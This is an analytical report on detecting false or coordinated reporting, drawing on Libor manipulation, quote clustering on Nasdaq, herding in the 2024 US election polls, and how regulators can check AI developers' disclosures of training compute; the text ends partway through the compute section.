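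To set the dollar rate, the British Bankers' Association asked 16 banks every working day what interest rate they could borrow at from other banks just before 11 a.m. It discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. Other currencies had their own panels, and about 40 banks set a similar rate for the euro, called Euribor. According to the Second Circuit (2016), a US federal appeals court, the rules required each bank to use its own judgement and keep its quote confidential until the association had published the rate. The association then released every quote under the bank's name, so each bank could see the others' figures before it filed again the next morning.

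### How false quotes move the average

Discarding the extreme quotes limits one bank's influence but does not eliminate it. Suppose a smaller panel has eight banks, A to H, whose honest quotes run from 5.30% to 5.37% in steps of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). The organiser drops the two highest and two lowest quotes and averages the middle four. The table shows the result when the banks with the highest borrowing costs submit false low quotes.

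| Banks that file falsely | Rate if they file 5.25% | Rate if they file 5.00% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.335% | 5.335% |
| H | 5.325% | 5.325% |
| G and H | 5.315% | 5.315% |
| F, G and H | 5.295% | 5.233% |

The organiser discards H's false quote as one of the two lowest, so Bank B's 5.31% enters the average, F's 5.35% drops out, and the rate falls by one basis point. With one or two false quotes, lowering them further has no more effect. With three, one false quote stays in the average, and the colluders can move the rate as far as they like. On the real panel of 16, doing this took five banks, as Youle (2014) points out in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*.

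Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, calculated how far banks could have moved three actual benchmark rates between January 2005 and June 2012. By the end of that period, the three rates had bank panels of different sizes.

| Three-month rate | Banks on the panel | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
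| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 basis points | 1.50 basis points |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 basis points | 0.54 basis points |

Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could make or lose €68 million on a one-basis-point change in the benchmark rate. Eisl and colleagues found that using the median quote would have cut the effect of manipulation by about a third.

### Two motives for a false quote

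The first motive was to look creditworthy, because a bank that reported paying more than its rivals to borrow could be suspected of having lost lenders' trust. In early September 2007, Barclays filed dollar quotes 6 to 9 basis points above the next highest bank's for three loan lengths, and a Bloomberg column drew attention to them. Senior managers then told the staff who filed the quotes to stay closer to the other banks. According to the regulators' findings that Youle reproduces, on one day that November the staff thought 5.50% was the right figure for one loan length but filed 5.30%, the same as another bank.

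The second motive was profit. Banks held contracts that paid out according to Libor, and traders asked the colleagues who filed the quotes to help move the rate up on some days and down on others, depending on the traders' positions. In March 2006 a Barclays submitter told a trader to expect a quote one basis point below the correct one. Britain's financial regulator examined about 100 such requests and found that the bank's quotes were consistent with them around 70% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened anyway, since an honest quote sometimes moves in the direction a trader wants.

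These motives should leave different patterns. A bank that wants to look sound always quotes too low, with the largest errors in a crisis, and tries not to stand out. Many banks may do this at once without contact because they share the incentive. A bank that wants to profit may push its quote either way, usually by a small amount, and its best quote depends on where the cut-off for the average lies. Banks with opposite positions will push in opposite directions on the same day.

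### From default insurance to unchanging quotes

In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* ran the first public test of Libor by comparing banks' quotes with the prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default. In theory, a bank's borrowing cost should be close to the riskless interest rate plus the price of insuring against that bank's default. Several banks had quoted rates well below that sum. The newspaper acknowledged that its analysis did not prove that the banks were lying.

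The anchor was unreliable because lending between banks had partly dried up and trading in default insurance had problems of its own, so the old relationship between the two could have broken down without manipulation. Other anchors pointed the same way, however. Before August 2007, dollar Libor was usually 6 to 12 basis points above the rate that dealers bid for dollar deposits outside the United States. For most of the next four years, it was 10 to 40 below that rate. Youle also cites work that compared Libor with banks' bids for Federal Reserve loans and with records of actual lending, and found it 10 to 30 basis points too low just after the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but statistically no different at other times. Together the anchors are strong evidence that Libor was too low at the worst of the crisis, but they cannot show whether the banks colluded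 or each underreported for fear of looking weak.

In *Libor manipulation?*, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues (2012) compared Libor quotes from January 2007 to May 2008 with other short-term rates, default-insurance prices and the banks' market values. They found some odd individual quotes, but judged the evidence inconsistent with a material manipulation of the one-month dollar rate. Barclays has since admitted to manipulating dollar Libor, and its traders' requests mostly concerned the one-month and three-month rates. Both can be true, because a bank can file false quotes without moving the average enough for this kind of comparison to detect.

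Two of the same researchers, Abrantes-Metz and Metz, later reached a much more accusing conclusion in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (2012). They noticed that the one-month dollar rate barely moved between August 2006 and August 2007. The eight quotes that determined it were nearly identical every day, so their coefficient of variation was close to zero. The coefficient dropped abruptly at the start of the period and rose abruptly at the end.

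Abrantes-Metz and Metz examined the first days. On 8 August 2006, 14 of the 16 banks quoted 5.370%. The next day 12 of them quoted 5.330%, a figure no bank had used since June. Abrantes-Metz and Metz argued that banks learning only from one another's past quotes would have converged gradually and could not have jumped together to a new number in sealed reports. They also argued that independent banks of different sizes and risks should not have had identical costs. They considered explicit collusion the most likely explanation but said the pattern did not prove it.

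US monetary policy offers a simpler explanation. On 8 August 2006 the Federal Reserve ended a two-year run of interest-rate rises and left its target at 5.25%, where it stayed until September 2007. The announcement came after that day's Libor quotes, so the quotes of 9 August were the first to reflect it. Banks that had allowed for a possible rise all had reason to cut their quotes slightly, at the same time and by about the same amount. Abrantes-Metz and Metz note that two other short-term rates kept moving during the year. One was an overnight rate, whose daily changes matter little to someone borrowing for a month. The other was the yield on US government bills, which also depends on demand for very safe assets.

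The Federal Reserve's decision alone does not explain why so many banks chose exactly the same figure. But markets then saw the large banks as about equally safe, most banks rounded their quotes, and each could see what the others had filed the day before. These common causes could produce near-identical quotes without any agreement, so the case for explicit collusion is much weaker than Abrantes-Metz and Metz suggest. The low-dispersion test would have flagged these banks because common causes made their quotes similar, just as it flags honest laboratories that share software.

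Banks also often repeated their own quotes. Youle found that 41% of three-month dollar quotes between 2005 and January 2011 did not change from the previous day, even though related rates moved. The share reached 62% in the last part of that period, when the Federal Reserve held its target rate near zero. A bank that rounds its figure and sees little news will also repeat its quote, so this pattern is as consistent with careless reporting as with collusion.

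### Bunching at the fourth-lowest quote

Youle's test looks for the mark that the profit motive should leave at the cut-off. Let c be a bank's true borrowing cost, q its quote, and v its gain when Libor rises by one unit, which is negative if the bank profits from a fall. The number δ measures how quickly the risk of punishment grows as the quote departs from the truth. Raising the quote slightly raises Libor by an eighth as much, but only if the quote is among the middle eight. If G is the probability of that, the gain is vG/8 per unit and the cost is δ(q − c). The bank does best where the two are equal:

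q = c + (v / 8δ) · G

A bank that wants a lower rate and knows the other 15 quotes will lower its own only as far as the fourth-lowest of them. Below that point the association discards its quote, so G is zero and a lower quote only makes the lie bigger. In the eight-bank example, H could have had the same effect by quoting 5.31%, level with the second-lowest of the others, instead of 5.25%. Banks that want a higher rate should likewise bunch at the fourth-highest quote.

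Honest quotes may also lie close together, so Youle needed to estimate how much bunching to expect without manipulation. He predicted each bank's quote from all the banks' recent quotes. This method allows for similar banks moving together over the long run, but doesn't assume that a bank follows whichever rival is fourth-lowest that day. He then counted the quotes that fell within one basis point below the fourth-lowest of the other 15. If banks were manipulating Libor, fewer quotes than predicted should fall in this range, because a manipulating bank would lower its quote to the fourth-lowest but no further.

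| Period | Predicted share of quotes in the strip | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to July 2007 | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| August 2007 to August 2008 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| September 2008 to January 2009 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| February to September 2009 | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The gap is statistically significant in every period but the last. Many of the quotes missing from the strip were at or just above the fourth-lowest quote. The gap was widest before the crisis, when banks had little reason to worry about looking weak, which supports profit as the motive.

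Rounding may account for part of the gap. About 65% of quotes were whole basis points, so two honest banks whose costs differ by a third of a basis point may file the same number, and the tie looks like bunching. Youle chose the widths of his strips with rounding in mind, but his predicted quotes do not fall on round numbers as the real ones do. The test is also better at detecting manipulation in a panel than at identifying which banks did it. If an honest bank's quote happens to be fourth-lowest, manipulators move theirs next to it, and in Youle's simulations honest banks failed the test more often than its nominal 5% rate.

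The test gave little support for a single cartel. Youle checked whether banks bunched at the same times and found at most a loose connection. Different banks seemed to push in opposite directions on the same days, and the groups kept changing. He concluded that the data fitted separate episodes of manipulation, with occasional cooperation among a few banks. Even the loose connection could have come from a common cause, such as the settlement dates of standard futures contracts.

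### Estimates of the true rate

Later studies used models like this one to estimate what Libor would have been with honest quotes. In a second chapter, Youle dropped the assumption that banks know one another's quotes and estimated each bank's chance of influencing the average. If a bank's quote departed further from its predicted borrowing cost on days when it had more influence, he attributed the difference to the bank's contracts. He found that Libor was largely accurate before the crisis and about eight basis points too low afterwards. Before the crisis, the quotes were so close together that a manipulator had almost no room to move the average, which explains why widespread bunching did little harm. He calculated that the eight-basis-point error cost American municipalities $455 million on the $500 billion of contracts they held tied to such rates.

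This estimate leaves out the banks' wish to look creditworthy. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, modelled both motives using only the banks' quotes from September 2007 to the end of 2010. After Lehman Brothers failed, Libor was at least 25 basis points too low on average, mainly because banks wanted to look creditworthy.

The reports alone cannot reveal a shared bias, as proved earlier in this report, so Bonaldi's result depends on added assumptions. One is that every bank on the panel faced the same average borrowing cost over time. Another is that the fluctuations specific to each bank have the same mean and median. In the model, quotes that are persistently lower than other banks', or skewed, count as misreporting, so a bank that could actually borrow cheaply would look dishonest. As a check, Bonaldi dropped the assumption of equal average costs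 and still found that banks misreported mainly to look creditworthy, but that version needs an outside measure of costs and cannot estimate the true rate.

Both models assume that every bank chooses its quote independently. They show that a large and lasting distortion could arise without any agreement, but because of that assumption they cannot show that it did.

The best check on the statistical evidence comes from comparing banks that regulators later punished with the rest of the panel. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, a study of quotes from 2001 to 2012, found stronger signs of manipulation for the punished banks. The signs disappeared for all banks after investigations began in 2010. This is good evidence that the tests detect false reporting, but weaker evidence of agreement between banks, since regulators also punished banks whose own traders had influenced their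 quotes.

### What the settlements and courts established

Regulators relied on messages and phone calls rather than patterns in the quotes. Eisl and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to identify manipulation on a particular day from the quotes, because banks' positions in the ranking changed so often. Barclays settled in June 2012 for over $400 million, and UBS paid $1.5 billion that December. By May 2015, banks had paid more than $9 billion in fines and settlements.

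The Barclays findings describe both parallel conduct and cooperation between banks. Barclays' own staff explained that managers lowered quotes because they believed other banks were doing so, and one manager complained to the association that "the pack sort of stays low". Traders also asked other banks for help, and the findings implicate at least four banks in cooperating. Barclays' traders tried to influence Euribor too. Since one bank could hardly move a rate set by about 40 banks, Youle infers that many must have taken part.

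Most of the criminal cases have failed. Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over Libor and Euribor. Eleven were acquitted, seven were convicted at trial and two pleaded guilty. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays. The trial judges had misdirected the juries on the law, so Hayes did not get a fair hearing for his defence that the quotes were not false and that he had not been dishonest. According to The Independent's *Traders found guilty of rigging interest rates have convictions quashed*, the court still saw "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted. Prosecutors did not seek a retrial.

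In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more former Barclays employees, whose juries had received almost identical directions, according to AP's *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*. Two days later it overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty, according to Fakti.bg's *London court overturns trader Christian Bitars conviction*. Only one of the nine British convictions remains. In 2022 a US appeals court had overturned two traders' convictions, holding that prosecutors had not proved the quotes false, because for Libor each bank had to state a rate at which it could borrow, and several answers might be true.

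These rulings did not reverse the banks' settlements or cast doubt on the messages, but they mean researchers can no longer treat the convicted traders as proven manipulators when judging how well a test performed. They also show a problem that comparing reports cannot solve, which is that when a question allows a range of honest answers, a reporter can choose the convenient end of the range without filing a false figure.

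Investors tried to prove that all 16 banks on the dollar panel had conspired to keep the rate low. In September 2025 a federal judge in New York, Naomi Reice Buchwald, dismissed the remaining claims before trial. According to Paul, Weiss' *Deutsche Bank Wins Summary Judgment in USD LIBOR MDL*, an account by the lawyers of one of the winning banks, the banks had handed over nearly 3.8 million documents and more than 93,000 audio files. The judge called the alleged conspiracy "economically senseless" and found no direct evidence of it. She also faulted the investors' experts for ignoring the financial crisis as another possible cause of low quotes.

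The investors have appealed, and the American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports them, has criticised the ruling. Under US law, parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. A plaintiff without direct evidence usually also needs "plus factors", facts that fit joint action better than separate action. The institute argues that the record contains stronger evidence than plus factors, including 367 occasions on which banks reportedly told brokers what they planned to quote. A Bank of America employee also testified to a "general understanding" of where quotes would fall. The judge thought the phrase might only describe a view of the market, but the institute says a jury should decide.

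The institute also argues that sixteen banks are too many to coordinate by watching one another, and that sealed quotes leave no leader to follow. It adds that the quotes stayed close together in 2008, when the crisis should have driven them apart. The argument about coordination has some merit, but the banks could follow the previous day's published quotes. The claim about 2008 is hard to reconcile with Youle's figures for the three-month rate, in which the average gap between the upper and lower cut-offs rose from 3.4 basis points before the crisis to 48 in the months around Lehman's failure. The quotes did spread out, although true borrowing costs may have spread out even more.

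On the evidence so far, a standing agreement among all 16 banks is less likely than a mixture of shared fear and smaller deals between traders. The messages support this explanation more directly than the statistics do. Of the statistical tests, the bunching test came closest to supporting it, because it examined which banks moved together as well as how close their quotes were.

### The missing odd eighths on Nasdaq

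Libor quotes were kept secret until the rate was published, but dealers on the Nasdaq stock market could see one another's prices all day. In the early 1990s, several dealers competed in each stock, each posting a bid, the price at which it would buy, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the inside spread, was income for dealers and a cost to investors. Dealers quoted most stocks in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest possible spread on those stocks was 12.5 cents.

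In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of the quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8, so the inside spread was almost always at least 25 cents. Comparable stocks on the New York Stock Exchange traded on the full range of eighths. Trading activity and other ordinary influences on spreads did not explain the difference. High costs could justify a wide spread, but not the absence of odd eighths, since a spread of 3/8 requires one in either the bid or the ask.

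Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began quoting in odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple on the next trading day. Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that almost all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft had made the change together.

This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than the original pattern. The costs of dealing in Microsoft did not halve overnight, so costs cannot have kept the spread wide. But publicity would frighten dealers who had merely followed a profitable custom as well as those who had an agreement. The change shows that dealers could have charged less, but not how they had come to charge the same.

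Other economists, including Paul Godek in 1996, offered an explanation based on how brokers routed orders. Many brokers sent their customers' orders to a chosen dealer by prior arrangement, and that dealer promised to match the best price on the market whatever its own quote. Suppose a dealer buys and sells 10,000 shares a day at a spread of 25 cents and earns $2,500. If it halves the spread, it must handle 20,000 shares to earn as much. Under these arrangements, however, most of the extra orders would go to other dealers, who would match the new price. Each dealer therefore had little reason to undercut the others, even if they had not colluded.

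Order routing is a convincing explanation for wide spreads, and it would have made any agreement easier to keep. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the missing odd eighths, because the spreads narrowed on 27 May even though the routing arrangements were still in place. Routing could explain that change only if fear of regulators suddenly outweighed the dealers' usual incentives.

The US Justice Department came closest to resolving the matter. In 1996 it sued 24 dealers and described a "quoting convention" that traders enforced by phoning and pressing colleagues at other firms who broke it. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a separate lawsuit by investors ended in settlements of about $1 billion. The calls provided evidence that quotes could not, because a dealer who merely follows a custom has no need to phone a rival and complain. They suggest a joint undertaking,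 even if the dealers never met to agree on it. As part of the settlement, the firms agreed to record and review a sample of their traders' calls, so that a later inquiry would not have to rely on quotes alone.

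## Election polls in 2024: a false alarm examined

In the Libor and Nasdaq cases, recorded conversations supplied evidence that the quotes could not. Nobody has such recordings of the firms that polled voters before the 2024 US presidential election. But researchers later had the dates of the published polls, the raw interviews behind some of them and the election result, so they could look for the cause of a flag that one analyst had raised publicly.

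The analyst was Nate Silver, well known in the United States for his election forecasts. Shortly before the vote, he examined October's polls in the seven swing states, where the race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump looked closest. *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024) reports that 193 of the 249 polls put the candidates within 2.5 percentage points of each other. Silver calculated that the chance of so many close results was 1 in 9.5 trillion, even if every state was exactly tied.

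He suspected herding, in which a pollster adjusts or withholds a result that is out of line with other firms' results. Herding does not require an agreement, so it is not coordinated misreporting in the strict sense, but it would narrow the spread of the polls in the same way and is just as hard to distinguish from a common cause.

### The odds of 1 in 9.5 trillion

Suppose a state is tied and a pollster interviews n randomly chosen voters. Each answer counts as +1 for Harris or −1 for Trump, with equal probability, so it has a standard deviation of 1. The poll's margin is the average of the n answers, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. For 800 voters that is 0.035, or 3.5 points.

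If the race was tied, about 52% of honest polls should show a lead of 2.5 points or less, since 2.5 points is 0.71 standard deviations of a single poll's lead. Among 249 polls, that is about 130, with a standard deviation of about 8. The actual count was 193, about eight standard deviations too high. Silver's published odds correspond to a chance of about 55% per poll, which fits samples of slightly over 900 people. His assumption of a tie favored the pollsters, because a real lead for either candidate would have put more polls outside the range.

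NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a separate count of 321 swing-state polls, which had an average sample of 863 people.

| Margin, rounded to a whole point | Expected in a tied race | Actual polls |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 11% | 21% |
| 1 point or less | 32% | 39% |
| More than 5 points | 10% | 3% |

The most striking gap is in the last row, where chance alone should have produced about 32 polls with a margin above 5 points, but there were 9.

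Both calculations assume that polls are independent and that each has the noise of a simple random sample, and the odds alone do not show which assumption failed. According to *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV*, pollsters could have caused the pattern by inventing interviews, changing their assumptions about who would vote, withholding unusual results, or adding points to Trump's share because polls had underestimated him before. The NBC10 Boston analysis also discusses copying, but describes it as less likely than many firms adjusting their samples in similar ways.

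### Why weighted polls vary less

Few people answer polls, and those who do are not typical of voters, so pollsters weight the answers. If a sample contains too few men, for example, each man's answer counts for slightly more. Many pollsters now also weight by how people say they voted in the previous election.

Prospect's *US election pollsters weren't as far off as people think* (2024) uses an imaginary election to show how weighting can remove noise from polls. Half the voters live in the north and all support one candidate, while the other half live in the south and all support the other. A random sample will usually contain slightly too many northerners or southerners and miss the tie. A pollster who weights each region to count for exactly half will find the tie every time.

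Real voters are less predictable, but Wang (2024), in *Herding, or judgment?*, simulated a more realistic case. In his example 45% of voters lean Democratic, 10% are independent and 45% lean Republican, and their chances of voting for the Democrat are 90%, 50% and 10%. Weighting each group to its known size removes the noise that comes from drawing too many people from one group. Only the uncertainty within groups remains:

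standard deviation of the margin = 2 · √[ Σ w_g · p_g(1 − p_g) / n ]

Here w_g is a group's share of voters and p_g is the probability that a member of the group votes for the Democrat. The sum is 0.45 × 0.09 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.106, compared with 0.25 for a simple random sample. In a poll of 800 people, this reduces the noise from 3.5 points to 2.3.

With that much noise, 72% of polls in a tied state should fall within 2.5 points, or about 180 of 249. A count of 193 or more would then occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is mildly unusual, compared with the earlier estimate of 1 in 9.5 trillion. Wang's proportions are only an illustration. Real weighting works less neatly, because pollsters do not know exactly who will vote and some people misremember their past vote.

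The share of national polls weighted by party or past vote had also risen, from about a quarter late in the 2016 campaign to about three-quarters in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024). *A few more thoughts on weighting* (2024) reports the effect of such weighting on CHIP50's own 50-state survey. With demographic weights alone, the survey's estimates were on average about 3 points more favourable to one side than the polling averages, and eight estimates differed by more than 5 points. Adding past vote reduced the average deviation to 1.4 points, and no estimate differed by more than 5.

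This showed that an innocent explanation was possible, but it did not rule out herding, because weighting also gives a pollster the means to herd. *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters’ decisions* (Clinton, 2024) showed that simple, defensible weighting choices could move the margin in a single poll by 8 points. A firm worried about standing out could try several defensible schemes and publish the result closest to other firms' results.

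British researchers faced the same ambiguity a decade earlier. The *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* found that the polls converged in the last week of the campaign in a way "consistent with herding". The inquiry thought deliberate collusion unlikely, but the narrow spread could not show why the polls had converged.

### The narrower spread in 2024

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviewed the 2024 polls and published its report in October 2025. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, by Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, covers 2,631 surveys from 2024, including 190 swing-state results from 44 firms in the last two weeks of the campaign.

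In swing states with at least five polls in the last two weeks, the standard deviation of the margins within each state averaged 2.3 points in 2024, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016.

The 2016 figure equals the noise of a random sample of 800 people, and the 2024 figure equals the noise in Wang's example. The second match is partly luck, since real polls differ in size and method. Still, the narrowing Silver found was too large to dismiss. In a state with 30 polls, the chi-square test described earlier would give a p-value of about 0.003 for a spread of 2.3 against an expected 3.5. Either herding or shared weighting would produce such a narrowing.

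### The before-and-after test

A firm can copy only polls that already exist, so Pasek and colleagues tested for copying by measuring how far each poll was from the average of other firms' polls in the seven days before its release and in the seven days after. If a firm copies, its polls should be closer to the earlier average. If it only shares a weighting method with its rivals, its polls should be about equally close to both averages, because a shared method makes polls similar regardless of which came first.

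Suppose a firm's interviews put Harris 5 points ahead, while the previous week's polls gave her an average lead of 1. The firm publishes a lead of 2. The next week, other firms' polls average a tie. The published figure is 1 point from the earlier average and 2 from the later one. One such case means nothing, since an honest firm would often get the same result by chance, but a firm that habitually copied would show this pattern over many polls.

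The test compares each poll with the averages of earlier and later polls, so it does not require an estimate of how far apart honest polls should be, the figure that distorted Silver's calculation. Steady movement in public opinion has little effect on the result, because it shifts both averages away from the poll by similar amounts. The test needs many reports on the same quantity, released at different times and reliably dated, and election polls meet these requirements.

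Overall, Pasek and colleagues found no significant difference between the two distances. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer to earlier polls than to later ones, and the results held when they allowed for each firm's lasting lean towards one party. If they tested all 44 swing-state firms at a two-sided 5% threshold, about one would show this result by chance even if every firm were honest.

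The result is weaker evidence about any single firm than it appears. Suppose a firm moves each of its results halfway towards the average of ten earlier polls, while all other firms report honestly and public opinion is stable. With noise of 3.5 points, its polls would typically lie 1.8 points from the earlier average and 2.1 from the later one. An analyst would need about 170 polls from that firm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and few firms publish that many.

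The timing test would also miss herding if every firm copied to the same degree. Later polls would be drawn towards the same consensus as earlier ones, so each poll would lie about as close to its successors as to its predecessors. The test is good at detecting a few strong copiers among honest firms. To detect herding by the whole industry, the task force needed evidence that could not have been influenced by other firms' published results.

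### The reweighting experiment

Raw interviews are such evidence, because a firm adjusts its results only after the interviews are done. Pasek and colleagues asked 86 polling organisations for the individual answers behind their polls, and 24 shared at least one file. The researchers ignored the firms' adjustments and weighted all the samples in the same way, to match common demographic figures and the 2020 election result.

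The published results should be closer together than the uniformly reweighted ones if firms pulled their figures towards one another, and about equally close if shared weighting caused the agreement. The table gives the average error and the spread at each stage. Each error is the poll's margin minus the true margin, so a positive figure means the polls overstated the Democrats' margin. The spread is wider than 2.3 because the samples cover many different contests.

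| Weights applied | Samples with a recorded 2020 vote: average error (spread) | Samples with the firm's own weights: average error (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +9.9 (7.5) | +8.6 (7.6) |
| Demographic | +5.1 (5.2) | +5.5 (4.0) |
| The firm's own | +4.3 (4.8) | – |
| The firm's own, then demographic | +3.5 (4.0) | – |
| Demographic and 2020 vote | – | +3.4 (4.1) |

Uniform weighting reduced the spread by between a third and a half, without any firm looking at another's results. The firms' own weights left a spread of 4.8, wider than the 4.1 the researchers got by weighting on demographics and 2020 vote, so there was no extra agreement for copying to explain.

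The experiment is less clear about why the spread fell between 2020 and 2024. Demographic weights account for most of the reduction in the table, but pollsters were already using them in 2020. Among the samples with the firm's own weights, adding the 2020 vote left the spread at about 4, although this comparison is rough because some samples had no record of that vote. The argument that political weighting caused the recent change therefore also relies on its growing use and on CHIP50's trial. In the task force's questionnaire, 68% of firms that weighted their polls said they always used a political variable, and 3% said they never did.

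Another weakness is that the 24 firms volunteered, and a firm that had tuned its results to match its rivals would have had good reason to keep its interviews private. Several members of the task force also work for organisations that conduct polls. Outsiders can repeat the timing test with public data, but they can't repeat the reweighting because the interviews remain confidential.

Neither method fully covers polls that firms chose not to publish. If a firm often withheld results that differed from earlier polls, its published polls would tend to be closer to those earlier polls, and the timing test might detect this. The reweighting experiment would miss it because it requires data files that the firm has not shared.

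The firms disagreed about particular groups of voters. Some polls had Harris leading by 25 points among Hispanic voters, and others had her behind. These differences make it unlikely that firms copied one another's whole surveys. They are weaker evidence against a firm adjusting only its headline figure, since its results for each group would still differ from its rivals'.

Together, the two methods make shared weighting a much better explanation than widespread herding. The timing test found almost no sign of individual copiers, and the reweighting produced as much agreement as there was among the published polls. Modest herding by a few firms remains possible.

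### The error that the polls shared

The election result showed that the polls were wrong even though they agreed with one another. In the last two weeks of the campaign, swing-state polls overstated Harris's margin by 2.0 points on average. If their errors had been independent, with a spread of 2.3 points, the average of 190 polls would have been within about 0.3 points of the truth. National polls overstated her margin by 2.5 points, and Prospect noted that virtually all of them erred in that direction.

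State presidential polls in 2024 missed by 3.0 points on average, regardless of direction, their smallest error since 1944. But 2024 was also the third presidential election in a row in which polls overstated the Democrats' margin.

Part of the error came from an assumption most firms shared, that the 2024 electorate would resemble that of 2020. But turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden. The polls also reached too few Republicans in Republican areas and overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters. Weighting to the previous election makes samples more accurate when voters behave as they did before, but when they do not, it can introduce the same error into many firms' results.

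CHIP50 had warned before the vote that an average of such polls is largely an average of the pollsters' modelling assumptions.

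## Disclosures of compute

To find out how much compute a developer used to train a model, or at least a limit on it, a regulator has to look in other companies' records, because no later event reveals the figure the way an election reveals polling errors. This approach works better for compute than for most other disclosures, because the chip seller, the data-centre owner, the cloud provider, the power supplier and the developer each see part of the same training run.

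### What developers must disclose

The EU requires developers to report the figure itself, while California and New York use it only to decide which developers their laws cover.

The EU's stricter rules begin at 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate its total compute before the main training run starts, so some reported figures are forecasts. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. Developers can leave out safety evaluations, exploratory research and the training of auxiliary models. They may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%.

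These duties have applied since August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must keep the filings confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must also keep records of their compute, training time and energy use. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's research centre, that regulators can ask for these records.

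California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York will apply the same compute threshold from January 2027, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both laws require transparency reports, but the reports do not have to state a compute total. A developer that puts a model's total at 9 × 10^25 files nothing about that model in either state, so officials there have no figure to check. New York's Department of Financial Services could change this, because the amended law gives it broad powers to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

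### Chips, time, speed and utilisation

One of the Commission's two suggested methods multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds and H each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 35%. The total is

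50,000 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26

The developer instead tells the Commission that it used 9.0 × 10^25 operations, which would keep the model below the American threshold. At full speed the chips would have performed 3.9 × 10^26, so the declared figure implies 23% utilisation.

That utilisation is low but possible. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and that AI training commonly reaches about 50%. A developer might do much worse because its chips kept failing or its engineers were new to the hardware.

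Peer comparison gives a narrower range. Suppose four other developers with similar chips file figures that imply utilisations of 33%, 35%, 38% and 41%. Their average is 36.75% and their standard deviation is 3.5 points. Four peers give only a rough idea of what is normal, so the analyst widens the standard deviation to 3.5 × √(1 + 1/4) = 3.9 points. The suspect's 23% is then 3.5 widened standard deviations below the average. By the t-distribution, which allows for small samples, an honest fifth developer would fall at least that far below the average about 2% of the time. If the analyst singled this developer out because it was the lowest of the five, the chance that the lowest of five honest developers would fall that far below the others is closer to 10%.

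The Commission's other method estimates compute from the model itself. For many large language models, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text, that the model processes:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

With a trillion parameters (P) and 23 trillion tokens (D), the total is again 1.4 × 10^26. To support its claim of 9 × 10^25, the developer would have to say that it used only 15 trillion tokens.

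Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. In this example the developer has understated its compute by a factor of 1.5, so comparing the two estimates would not expose the understatement. Developers also supply the inputs to both formulas, so a careful one could adjust the token count to match the false total.

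Peer comparison also fails if the developers collude. If all five understate their compute by a third, the other four will appear to have utilisations between 22% and 27%, so the fifth will look normal. The regulator therefore needs records that the developers did not write.

### Records from the other side

Each company involved in a training run has records that bear on a different part of the formula.

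| Party | What its records show | What they help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Chips shipped and their specifications | The number of chips and their peak speed |
| Data-centre owner | Chips installed and where they are | The number of chips |
| Cloud provider | Chips rented to each customer, and for how long | The number of chips and the training time |
| Power supplier | Electricity used over time | Whether the chips were busy |
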